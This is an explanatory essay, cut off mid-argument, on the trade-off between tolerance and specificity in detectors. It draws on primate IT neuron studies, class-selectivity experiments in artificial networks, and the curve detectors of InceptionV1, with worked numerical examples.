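Researchers often write that a detector has to give up tolerance to gain specificity. This can mean three things. The first is that moving a cut-off swaps misses for false alarms, as happened with the photographs of the two dogs, the wolf and the kennel. The second is that a more sharply tuned unit, which responds only to pictures close to its preferred one, will recognise its target in fewer forms. The third is that a whole network can't reject more non-targets without missing more targets.

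The claim about cut-offs is true of every detector. The claim about tuning is true of a single unit that is equally sharp in every direction, as many neurons in the monkey's visual system roughly seem to be. The claim about whole networks doesn't follow from either, and an example with three units whose responses feed into a maximum shows why.

### Dogs, wolves and a single unit

Imagine every picture as a point on a plane. Moving along the horizontal axis changes the angle from which the camera sees an animal, which is a nuisance variation because a dog stays a dog. Moving along the vertical axis changes the animal's identity, from a dog to a wolf. A unit's preferred picture lies at the centre of the plane, and its response to any other picture depends on the distance d between the two:

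$$r = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The response is 1 when d is zero and falls along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve as d grows. The tuning width σ sets how quickly it falls. With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit accepts every picture with d below σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ.

The dogs are spread evenly along the horizontal axis from −3 to 3. The wolves cover the same range of angles but are 2 units higher, so a wolf seen from angle v is at distance √(v² + 4) from the preferred picture.

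| Detector | Dog views accepted | Wolf views accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow unit, σ = 1 | 39% | 0% |
| Wide unit, σ = 3 | 100% | 97% |
| Largest response of three narrow units, centred at −2, 0 and 2 | 100% | 0% |

The narrow unit accepts pictures within 1.18 of the centre, which covers 2.35 of the 6 units of length along which the dogs lie. It accepts no wolves, because none is closer to the centre than 2. The wide unit accepts pictures within 3.53 of the centre, which includes every dog and all but the most extreme views of the wolf.

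Lowering the narrow unit's cut-off makes it more tolerant but eventually less specific. With a cut-off just above 0.135, it accepts 67% of the dogs and still no wolves. At 0.044 it accepts 83% of the dogs and half of the wolves, and by the time it accepts every dog, at 0.011, it also accepts 75% of the wolves. Some such trade-off is unavoidable for any score, including the final output of a large network, because lowering a cut-off can only add pictures to the accepted set, so misses can't rise and false alarms can't fall.

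Widening the tuning changes the yes-or-no answers in the same way as lowering the cut-off. The wide unit with a cut-off of 0.80 accepts exactly the pictures that the narrow unit accepts with a cut-off of 0.135, because both accept everything inside the same circle of radius 2. Both units rank pictures by distance from the same point, so no width or cut-off lets a unit accept more than 67% of the dogs without also accepting a wolf.

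This limit comes from the unit's circular shape. A unit with a width of 3 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis would accept every dog and no wolf, so it would be both tolerant and specific. Such a unit is easy to build in the drawing because the dogs lie on a straight line. In real photographs, turning the dog changes thousands of pixel values in different ways at each step, so the views of one dog follow a curved path through a space with many dimensions. A single bell curve or weighted sum fits this path badly, but several narrow units placed along it can follow it, as the last row of the table shows.

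### AND-like tuning and OR-like pooling

The bell-shaped response comes from a standard account of how neurons become specific. A neuron or unit has several inputs, each with a preferred value c_i, and responds fully only when all of them are close to those values:

$$r = e^{-\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2/2\sigma^2} = \prod_i e^{-(x_i - c_i)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The response is a product, so one badly wrong input brings it close to zero. Researchers call such tuning AND-like because the unit responds strongly only when every input is right.

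If a change in lighting shifts every input by half of σ, each factor in the product is 0.88. A unit with one input then keeps 88% of its response, one with five inputs keeps 54%, and one with six keeps 47%, which is below the cut-off. Each further input makes the unit more specific, because fewer pictures match on all of them, and less tolerant, because a change in the target can reduce the match on more inputs. Zoccolan and colleagues simulated units of this kind and found that as the number of inputs grows, the share of possible input patterns that activate a unit shrinks roughly exponentially, and tolerance falls too. They got the same trade-off by keeping the number of inputs fixed and varying σ.

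A ReLU unit can similarly switch from AND to OR through a change in its offset. If two inputs are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is active only when both are 1. With an offset of −0.5, it is active when at least one is 1.

OR-like units build tolerance, usually by pooling several responses and keeping the largest, as in the last row of the table. A dog at any angle is close to at least one of the three preferred pictures, so at least one narrow unit responds above 0.5. A wolf is at least 2 away from all of them, so its largest response is at most 0.135. Taking the maximum matters because if a layer added the responses of many such units, eight partial matches of 0.135 would total 1.08, more than a single perfect match would produce.

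Pooling can also add false alarms. If the wolf is only 1 away from the dog on the identity axis, the single narrow unit accepts 21% of the wolf's views and the pooled detector accepts 62%, because each added unit brings its own false alarms. Halving the tuning width removes all the false alarms, but covering the dogs then takes six units instead of three, or more than 200 if the dog can also vary in size and position over equally long ranges. In this example, having both tolerance and specificity requires more units.

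Adding units to a network cannot always remove the trade-off. If a dog and a wolf are so far away that they produce the same few grey pixels, every detector has to give both pictures the same score. A dog detector must then either miss the dog or accept the wolf, and only a better picture, or one that shows more of the surroundings, can separate them.

### Alternating the two in depth

In 1999 Riesenhuber and Poggio published a model of the primate visual system that builds on Hubel and Wiesel's idea that a complex cell pools the outputs of simple cells. Units in one layer combine features with AND-like tuning, and units in the next pool over small changes by taking a maximum. The layers keep alternating in this way, so specificity and tolerance both build up gradually.

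The order in which a detector pools over positions and combines parts matters. Suppose a dog's head consists of a snout and an ear that always move together, so that both have the same position v, between −3 and 3. A detector that pools each part over all positions and then requires both would also accept a picture with the snout at −2 and the ear at 2. That picture is not a dog's head, but the detector can't reject it because pooling has already discarded the positions.

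A better detector first uses AND-like units that need the snout and the ear near the same place c, and pools those. The response of such a unit to a real head is

$$e^{-\left((v-c)^2 + (v-c)^2\right)/2} = e^{-(v-c)^2}$$

which is above 0.5 only within 0.83 of c, compared with 1.18 for a unit with one part. The extra input has cost the unit tolerance, and it takes four units to cover the range instead of three. But with centres at −2.25, −0.75, 0.75 and 2.25, the largest response to the scrambled picture is 0.01.

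A network can keep the arrangement of parts without needing a separate unit for every arrangement in every position if it alternates between combining and pooling. Each layer must pool over only a short range, and the next layer must combine the results before any further pooling. Combining everything before pooling would require all those separate units, while pooling everything first would lose the arrangement.

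Kouh (2014), in *Learning selectivity and invariance through spatiotemporal Hebbian plasticity*, explains this design with an example. The description "a person with a red jacket" is so exact that it no longer fits when the same person puts on a blue one. Kouh, who had worked with Zoccolan on the monkey recordings, calls the trade-off "inevitable for a given level in the hierarchy", though several levels together can avoid it.

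To test this, Kouh built a small four-level network with a simple learning rule that connects units that are active together. Odd levels linked inputs that were active at the same moment, which produced units for patterns. Even levels linked inputs that were active one after another as an object moved across the picture, which produced tolerance to movement. Kouh showed the network two "objects", each a pair of slanted or straight lines. Units at higher levels carried more information about which object was present. They also carried more than a single-level network that responded equally rarely, so the gain didn't come from a different cut-off.

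Kouh then let a search program vary the architecture and scored each network on handwritten digits shifted by three pixels. Deeper networks did better on average, but the test used only 100 images and toy objects, and Kouh presents the work as a proof of concept. There is evidence of the same interleaving in area V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (Sharpee, 2016) describes models fitted to the responses of V4 neurons, in which several kinds of position tolerance alternate with the nonlinear steps that make a neuron respond to curved outlines.

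### What 94 neurons in the monkey's brain did

Visual signals in the monkey's brain pass from the primary visual cortex through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to whole objects. One popular idea was that an IT neuron could become so sharply tuned to a distinctive combination of features that tolerance would follow automatically, because the neuron would respond wherever that combination appeared and nothing else would have it.

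Zoccolan and colleagues tested for this trade-off in 94 IT neurons in two monkeys. They recorded each neuron's responses to 213 greyscale pictures, mostly of single objects, shown at five per second while the monkey waited for a red triangle. They measured specificity by sparseness. To measure tolerance, they took an object that drove the neuron strongly and moved it, varied its size between 1 and 6 degrees of visual angle, reduced its contrast from about 33% to 3% or less, and put another object next to it.

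Sparseness fell as tolerance rose for all four changes, with correlations between −0.3 and −0.46, and no neuron had the highest values of both. Neurons in the lowest third of the sparseness range had receptive fields more than twice as wide as those in the highest third, and adding a second object hardly affected their responses. In the sparsest neurons, a second object reduced the response to about the average of the responses to the two objects alone.

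The group checked several other explanations. Sparseness over 213 assorted objects might reflect differences in size or contrast, so for 49 neurons they also used series of pictures that blend one shape into another in five steps, such as one car into a different car. Neurons with sharper tuning along such a series were again less tolerant to all four changes. The relation did not arise by chance in simulated neurons that were all equally tolerant of clutter, and it remained after the group separated probable excitatory from probable inhibitory neurons.

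Still, correlations of −0.3 to −0.46 account for only 9% to 21% of the variation between neurons, so sparseness is a poor guide to a particular neuron's tolerance. Zoccolan and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had time to test only a few pictures per neuron, which made each measurement noisy, and OR-like pooling may partly undo the trade-off that AND-like tuning creates. The mean clutter index also depended on which neurons they chose. It was 0.74 in the new sample but 0.57 in an earlier experiment, where they had chosen half of the neurons for being very selective.

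The most useful result on whole networks came from a computer model, a later version of the kind of hierarchy that Riesenhuber and Poggio had proposed, which includes pooling by maximum. The model's final units differed in how many inputs they had, and when given the same pictures as the neurons, they showed the same trade-off. A hierarchy can therefore recognise objects tolerantly as a whole even though the more tolerant units at its last stage are less specific. A negative correlation between tolerance and specificity across the neurons of one area is thus no reason to think that the area as a whole has had to give up one for the other.

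### From V4 to inferotemporal cortex

Rust and DiCarlo compared V4 with IT, a later stage, and found that both specificity and tolerance increased, so the trade-off seen between neurons does not hold between these stages. They scrambled natural images in a way that kept simple statistics but destroyed how features fit together. The IT neurons as a group were much more sensitive to the scrambling, so they depend more on particular combinations of features. IT responses also distinguished objects better across changes in position, size and background.

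Within each area, neurons with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to scrambling. Larger fields usually also mean more tolerance to position, so by this measure specificity and one kind of tolerance rise together. Judged by sparseness, the same neurons would seem to show a trade-off between the two.

The difference arises because sparseness measures only how few pictures a unit accepts. In the example with the dogs and wolves, suppose the test pictures are spread evenly over the whole plane. The narrow unit accepts an area of 4.4, the three pooled units 12.5, and the wide unit 39. The pooled detector accepts nearly three times as many pictures as the narrow unit, so its sparseness is lower, although it rejects every wolf. Lower sparseness can therefore mean either that a unit has lost specificity or that it has gained tolerance.

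DiCarlo and Rust (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, found that selectivity and tolerance increase together from V4 to IT in the brain. Neurons in the two areas had closely matched sparseness for natural images, and an average neuron in either area responded at more than half of its peak rate to about 10% of them. Within both areas, neurons that were more sensitive to combinations of features had sparser responses, and more tolerant neurons had less sparse ones. Sparseness can stay constant from stage to stage while selectivity and tolerance both increase if AND-like steps make responses rarer and OR-like steps make them more common again.

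This makes the data from the 94 neurons weaker evidence about specificity, since some of the correlation between sparseness and tolerance would appear even without a trade-off. The finding still holds, because the series of blended shapes gave the same result and tested a narrower kind of specificity.

Tolerance grows similarly along the rat visual pathway. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports that a program reading neural activity was best at recognising objects across changes in position, size, rotation and brightness when it used neurons in LL, the area furthest along the pathway. These results don't show whether specificity also increased.

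### Keeping the response and keeping the order

*Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* also challenges the trade-off. Zhivago and Arun recorded 99 IT neurons in two monkeys. They tested each neuron with eight silhouettes, such as a camel, a jeep and a jug, and varied their size, position and orientation. They also made series of shapes that changed gradually from one silhouette to another.

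Absolute tolerance, meaning how much of the response remains after a change, showed the same pattern more strongly. Its correlation with sparseness was −0.81 for size, −0.77 for position and −0.85 for orientation. Some of this came from neurons that fire at a steady rate even without a picture, which makes a neuron look both less sparse and more tolerant. Subtracting that background firing weakened the correlations to −0.46, −0.51 and −0.66.

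The correlation with selectivity changed sign for relative tolerance, which is how well a neuron keeps its order of preference among shapes. More selective neurons kept their order better, with correlations of 0.55 for size, 0.39 for position and 0.33 for orientation. A neuron with a wide range of responses might keep its order better just because noise is less likely to change it. When Zhivago and Arun corrected for how consistently each neuron responded to repeated showings, the correlations fell to 0.31, 0.26 and 0.23, small but still positive.

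The units with σ = 1 and σ = 3 reproduce both findings. These are their responses to the dog and the wolf at four angles:

| Angle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow unit, dog | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| Narrow unit, wolf | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.0015 |
| Wide unit, dog | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Wide unit, wolf | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

By angle 3 the narrow unit has lost 99% of its response to the dog and the wide unit has lost 39%, so the narrow unit has much less absolute tolerance. But at every angle the narrow unit responds 7.4 times as strongly to the dog as to the wolf, while the wide unit responds only 1.25 times as strongly. A little random variation is therefore less likely to reverse the narrow unit's preference for the dog.

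That advantage disappears once the responses are small enough. If each response varies randomly by about 0.1, the narrow unit separates the two animals better at angles 0 and 1. At angle 3, the gap between its responses is only 0.01, much smaller than the noise, while the wide unit still has a gap of 0.12.

Zoccolan and colleagues saw something like this when they compared each neuron's responses to an effective and an ineffective object. Changes of position reversed the preference in 15% of cases for highly selective neurons and 7% for weakly selective ones. Changes of contrast reversed it in 23% and 14%. The reversals were small, and probably happened when both responses were near zero. Changes of size reversed it in 0% of cases for highly selective neurons and 4% for weakly selective ones, which fits what Zhivago and Arun found. Zhivago and Arun tested positions only up to 4.5 degrees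 from the centre of gaze, whereas Zoccolan and colleagues tested up to 11 or 12 degrees, where many selective neurons have stopped responding.

Zhivago and Arun concluded that the trade-off arises because each IT neuron has its own sharpness, which applies to every kind of change. Sharpness along one series of blended shapes predicted sharpness along another, with a correlation of 0.70. In 28 neurons also tested with textures, sharpness for textures correlated with sharpness for shapes at 0.68. In the plane, the region each neuron accepts is closer to a circle than to a long strip. Such a neuron has to lose absolute tolerance as it gets sharper, so their account explains the trade-off in single neurons more than it contradicts it.

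The loss matters less if a later stage can combine the responses of many neurons to recover the tolerance each one lacks. A more recent study, *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, gives a direct example from V4. Natural texture raises the response at most recording sites there, but so does contrast, so a single site usually can't distinguish a low-contrast natural texture from high-contrast noise. A weighted sum over many sites could distinguish them after the researchers removed the direction in which contrast changed the activity. This worked because the sites differed widely in how much texture affected them.

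This kind of recovery is harder for clutter, which can take nearly unlimited forms. When a monkey knows in advance which object to look for, or where to look, neurons in these areas respond more as they would if that object were alone. Zoccolan and colleagues take this as a sign that, for clutter, the brain works toward absolute tolerance in individual neurons.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity in artificial networks

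In an artificial network, researchers can change the specificity of the units and see what happens to the whole. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the loss that rewards or penalises class selectivity during training:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The sum is the usual classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c. The term μ_SI is the class selectivity of the units, averaged within each layer and then across layers. Training lowers class selectivity when α is negative and raises it when α is positive. The average excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes.

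They trained an 18-layer network, ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the extra term, the units had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and the network labelled 51.6% of the test pictures correctly. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Accuracy dropped below that level only when selectivity was reduced further. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest increase they tried, and by α = 5 accuracy had dropped to about 25%.

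Lowering selectivity did not make two other networks, trained on a smaller set of photographs (CIFAR10), more accurate, but it did little harm. One kept its accuracy with selectivity 2.5 times lower, and lost about two percentage points when selectivity was nearly zero.

A penalty on the class selectivity of single units could leave the same selectivity spread over combinations of units, where measuring single units would miss it. To check this, the researchers searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty got stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. The penalty seems to have reduced selectivity in most of the network but left it near the output, where classification depends on it.

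The paper's title overstates what this result means for specificity. A unit has high class selectivity only if it responds to just one of the listed classes. A unit that responds only to wheels is highly specific, but its class selectivity is low because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. Increasing class selectivity probably makes the network worse by stopping units from serving several classes. The experiment also didn't measure the tolerance of individual units, so it isn't a direct test of the trade-off.

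When a classifier gives each picture one label, every wrong label is a miss for the correct class and a false alarm for another. A network that is more accurate on the same pictures therefore makes fewer errors of both kinds. ResNet18 was more accurate with less selective units, so how sharply units respond to classes is a poor guide to how the whole network balances misses and false alarms.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then tested how the penalty affects accuracy on pictures unlike those in training. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, they used Tiny ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Lowering selectivity improved ResNet18's accuracy on all 15, and average accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2. A deeper network improved on 14 of the 15.

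On adversarial examples, networks with higher class selectivity instead kept more of their accuracy once the alterations were large enough to matter. Leavitt and Morcos found that a small change in the picture can change the output more in networks with low selectivity, and that single units in those networks react to small changes more evenly from one picture to the next. They suggest that this gives an attacker more to exploit, while random damage gets diluted across many units.

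Training for robustness also changed class selectivity. AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each picture, lowered it, and training on adversarial examples raised it. Changing the selectivity made no difference on a set of ordinary photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

These experiments therefore did show a trade-off in whole networks, between two kinds of robustness. It appeared when the researchers varied one setting in a few small classifiers, whose accuracy on corrupted pictures was low throughout, and they warn against generalising far beyond that. They also note that some techniques for resisting adversarial examples improve accuracy on corrupted pictures too, so not every method has to make this trade-off.

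## Curve detectors: a unit that is both tolerant and specific

A single unit can avoid the trade-off between tolerance and specificity if it is selective for one property and tolerant of variation in the others. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 come close. Each one responds to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation, across many sizes, colours and textures, and stops responding as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls them probably the best characterised neurons in the network.

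Most of the evidence concerns unit 379 in the layer mixed3b, which researchers write as 3b:379. It is one of ten curve detectors in that layer. The six researchers who wrote *Zoom In* thought they would need a week to understand the ten units, and spent months. They picked curves because a curve detector sits between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or cars, which many researchers doubt. A program can also draw any number of curves to order. The group makes four claims:

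- Causality: the curve itself makes the unit respond, not something that tends to accompany curves.
- Generality: the unit responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the unit has no second meaningful target.
- Family: the curve detectors together cover all orientations.

Generality is a claim about tolerance and purity is a claim about specificity. Causality rules out a proxy.

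### Clocks

Clocks appear in many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379, so the group used two tests to rule out the possibility that it is a clock detector.

One method was to synthesise images that maximise the unit's activation, which the group calls feature visualisation. The images showed curves every time, even when the program also rewarded variety among them. If clock hands or numerals raised the activation, they should have appeared in some of the images.

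The images had one oddity, a fringe of short lines at right angles to the curve, which the group calls combing. They suggest this may be because many curves in photographs have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock's rim. If so, the unit has picked up a little of what surrounds curves in its training pictures. They list several other explanations without favouring any.

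In the other test, the group examined why a particular photograph activates the unit. Before the ReLU, the unit's value s is a weighted sum plus an offset, and the sum splits exactly into one contribution from each unit and position in the previous layer. For a given photograph, the group used these contributions to synthesise an image of what the contributing units respond to. The images showed curves, which suggests that the unit responds to the arcs in its top photographs and would do so without the clock.

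### Eight hundred images sorted by hand

The images that activate the unit most strongly don't show what triggers its weaker responses, and most of its responses are weak. The average of s across the dataset is about −200, and the unit fires in only 11% of cases. Among those cases, activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

To see the full range of responses, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units so that strong responses were not underrepresented. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve (too flat, say, or slightly off in orientation), unrelated, and opposing curve (more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation). The labels separated well by activation, with strong responses coming from curves, weaker ones increasingly from imperfect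 curves, and the most negative values from opposing curves.

Still, many images that activated the unit had the label "unrelated". When the group visualised the contributions to the unit's activation for these images, many showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. He reported that looking at hundreds of curves had made it hard to tell a subtle one from an illusion. The group suggests that the unit is better than people at detecting such curves. That is possible, but the check is not independent, because most of the contributing units are themselves early curve detectors, and the visualisation would show a curve even if they had responded to something else by mistake.

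The group did not publish a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of responses that are correct (precision) against the share of targets found (recall) as the cut-off moves. They reasoned that clear curves are rare, so recall would mostly reflect mistakes in labelling the many images that barely activate the unit. Suppose the unit finds all 10 real curves in a set of 10,000 images, 8,900 of which barely activate it. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of those 8,900 images as curves, that adds 89 false targets, and the apparent recall is 10 out of 99, or about 10%, even though the unit found every real curve.

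The reason is sound, but the unit's miss rate on photographs is still unknown. If the labels are correct, most curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. The group thinks labelling error explains at least part of this, but nobody has shown how much.

The researchers measured how much each activation level contributes to the unit's average, multiplying the activation by how often it occurs. A response of 20 in 5% of cases adds 1 to the average, and so does a response of 500 in 0.2% of cases. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's expected activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. A sceptic could object that 45% is a lot to attribute to error, and the labelling isn't enough to tell whether that objection is right.

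### Drawn curves and angles

Drawn stimuli avoid the labelling problem, because the program that draws a curve also records its radius and orientation. The most effective drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The unit tolerated a wide range of radii, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

The detector's tolerance to orientation depended on the curve's radius. It responded to nearly straight lines in only a narrow band of orientations and to tight curves in a much wider one, because a tighter curve contains more orientations. A full circle contains the preferred arc at every rotation, so no detector of this kind could tell one rotation of a circle from another.

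A unit that responded to anything with roughly the right direction would pass these tests too, so the group drew angles made of two straight arms meeting at a corner. The unit responded weakly when either arm lay along the tangent of its preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The group then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc, and the peak response grew at every step. The unit's specificity is therefore a matter of degree. It responds most strongly to smooth arcs, less to corners and least to straight edges.

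To test the claim that the curve detectors form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one of them. That detector's response fell along a bell-shaped curve while the next detector's response rose. A single unit therefore tolerates little rotation, but the ten detectors together are roughly equivariant to it.

### How earlier layers build the detector

Four neighbouring layers contain curve detectors, and 3b is the third. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of one orientation and width, feed units for rough lines. The rough-line units feed units for lines and early curves, which together feed the curve detectors in 3b.

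The first curve units, two layers before 3b, come in two types. Concentric-curve units respond most strongly to several nested arcs of the same orientation and increasing radius, and the group believes they help make later units tolerant of differences in radius. Combed-edge units respond most strongly to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. In the next layer, 3a, units respond to single curves but also weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the group calls an echo. The units in 3b have no echoes.

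The weights between 3a and 3b suggest why. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe the 5 by 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve unit to a 3b unit of the same orientation. The positive weights themselves form a curve, so the 3b unit looks for a small piece of curve at each point along its arc, lying along the tangent. Early units of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. A simplified version, with made-up numbers, has five points on the arc, a weight of 1 for early curves that agree, −1 for those that oppose, and an offset of −3:

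| Picture | Agreeing pieces | Opposing pieces | s | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc that fits | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Slightly flatter arc | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight edge touching the arc | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Arc bending the other way | 0 | 5 | −8 | 0 |

A flatter arc still activates the detector because most of its pieces match the preferred curve, which adds some tolerance to radius beyond any supplied by the early units. A straight edge doesn't activate it because there is too little evidence of a curve, while an arc curving the opposite way provides evidence against the preferred curve.

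Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that this weight pattern repeats across the family, so rotating the pattern for one curve detector gives approximately the pattern for another. They illustrate this with four detectors 90 degrees apart, chosen because their weights are clean, so the typical case is probably messier. The network's design did not impose this rotation. They also trained a network whose design forced half of its units to come in 16 rotated copies. Because they had not tuned it, it classified images very badly, but it also learned curve detectors.

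The repetition makes the circuit, which has about 50,000 weights, much easier to understand. Shah estimates that explaining one copy instead of all of them reduces the work about fiftyfold. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their understanding in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by setting the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand. One of them did this without looking at the original weights. The hand-made units approximate the learned ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

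This is strong evidence that the group understands how the network detects a curve's shape. It supports only part of the generality claim, because Shah notes that the hand-made version lacked the original's robustness to colours and textures. The learned units presumably get that robustness from the many smaller weights that the simple account leaves out.

### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Higher layers can use the same method for a target whose appearance varies in a less orderly way. InceptionV1's dog-head unit responds to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues traced this response through three layers, where one set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image set responds to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. A unit then adds their outputs and responds to either, a pattern the group calls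 unioning over cases.

The learned circuit keeps track of position, although the network could have reached the same tolerance more simply by looking for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the receptive field. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. When the last unit adds the two cases, its positive weights extend in opposite directions from the centre, so the snouts end up in the same place. The circuit combines parts before it pools, which lets a detector reject a scrambled head.

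The group also reports that when they removed the unit for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, so later layers depend on that pathway. The circuit is tolerant only of the cases it contains. A dog seen from directly above would need its own pathway.

### Tiny changes and missing orientations

At fine resolution, a curve detector's response is no longer smooth. On the drawn curves, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The group therefore calls the units fragile, and found similar behaviour as early as the Gabor filters in the network's second layer. They varied only orientation and curvature, and expect worse cases when every pixel can vary. Broad tolerance to radius and colour can evidently coexist with sharp sensitivity to details that don't matter, as Tausani and colleagues also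 found in ResNet-50's output units.

The family of ten curve detectors leaves two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. This is partly because layer 3b also has double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps. Double curve detectors fail the purity test, so single units may not be the right thing to examine.

Gorton took this up with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

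$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a direction in the layer, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active. On drawn curves, some features matched known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no single unit detects. Unit 3b:359, which detects curves in two orientations, split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double feature shrank and the two single ones grew. Gorton presents this as an early report based on examples, but it suggests that the network covers the missing orientations with combinations of units.

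### Curves in other networks

Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but describe that evidence as anecdotal. They also note that two units can respond to much the same pictures while detecting different things, so a resemblance between units in different networks is, on its own, weak evidence that they detect the same thing.

Training a network to recognize objects doesn't guarantee that it can detect every kind of curve. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, hid a path of 12 aligned striped patches among 244 randomly oriented ones. A simple classifier applied to the layers of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet could tell whether a path was present at most 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. After further training on the task itself, accuracy rose to 94.3%. These paths are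 much longer than the arcs that 3b:379 prefers, so the result doesn't contradict the claims about that unit. But it shows that a network can have curve detectors and still be poor at joining separate pieces into a contour.

Vision transformers are a harder test because their design has little in common with InceptionV1's. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers. In a transformer trained on labelled images, they found second-layer features that each respond to curves at one angle and together cover all angles. They also traced a feature for the upper half of a curve back through a simpler curve feature and a line feature to features for colour contrast. They consider this circuit mechanistically similar to the one in InceptionV1.

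The similarity may be looser than that. To keep the circuits small, Kim and colleagues averaged each feature over all the patches, so the circuit shows which features feed the curve feature but not where in the image they do so, whereas in InceptionV1 the placement of the weights along the tangent is central to the mechanism. The earliest transformer features also depend on the grid of patches. One detects L-shaped corners that line up with a patch but fails when the same corner is split between patches. Convolutional layers largely avoid this failure of tolerance to position by design. All of these transformer features also come from an autoencoder and are not single units. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that recent studies have found several limitations in this method, and that people had to interpret the features by eye.

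## Too little tolerance: when a detector becomes a template matcher

A detector with too little tolerance, which researchers call a template matcher, responds to pictures that closely resemble a few stored ones and misses the same target when it looks different. It would fail a test like the one in which InceptionV1's curve detectors responded to arcs drawn by a program, since none of those arcs can have been among the network's training photographs.

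### Dot product, normalised correlation and threshold

A template is a stored list of numbers. The simplest way to compare a picture with it is the dot product, which is the weighted sum that every unit computes, with the template as the weights. The trouble with the dot product is that a bright picture scores high whatever it shows. Normalised correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's mean and dividing by the size of what remains:

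$$\rho(x,t) = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

Here x is the picture, t is the template, and the bars mark their means. The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the template is a striped patch of four pixels with values 9, 1, 9, 1.

| Picture | Pixels | Dot product | Normalised correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 9, 1, 9, 1 | 164 | 1 |
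| Dimmer copy | 5, 1, 5, 1 | 92 | 1 |
| Bright, almost even patch | 10, 9, 9, 10 | 190 | 0 |
| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 1, 9, 1, 9 | 36 | −1 |

The dot product scores the bright patch higher than the exact copy. Normalised correlation corrects this and gives the dimmer copy the maximum score, so it tolerates changes in brightness and contrast. It does not tolerate the shift, and gives the shifted stripes the lowest possible score.

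A template matcher accepts a picture when the correlation ρ between the picture's pixel values and the template's reaches a threshold. If both sets of values are normalized to have a mean of zero and a length of one, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2ρ, so a threshold of 0.9 accepts exactly the pictures within about 0.45 of the template. A matcher with several templates usually keeps the best score, which is equivalent to finding the nearest template.

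### The argument from narrowing

The argument that an intolerant detector turns into a template matcher has four premises:

1. A detector accepts an input when it is close enough to a pattern stored in its weights.
2. That pattern comes from the way the target looked in the training pictures.
3. Reducing tolerance shrinks the accepted region towards the pattern, so the inputs that remain are those most like the training examples.
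4. Some members of the target category look unlike those examples.

It follows that the response of a very intolerant detector tracks resemblance to the examples and no longer tracks membership of the category.

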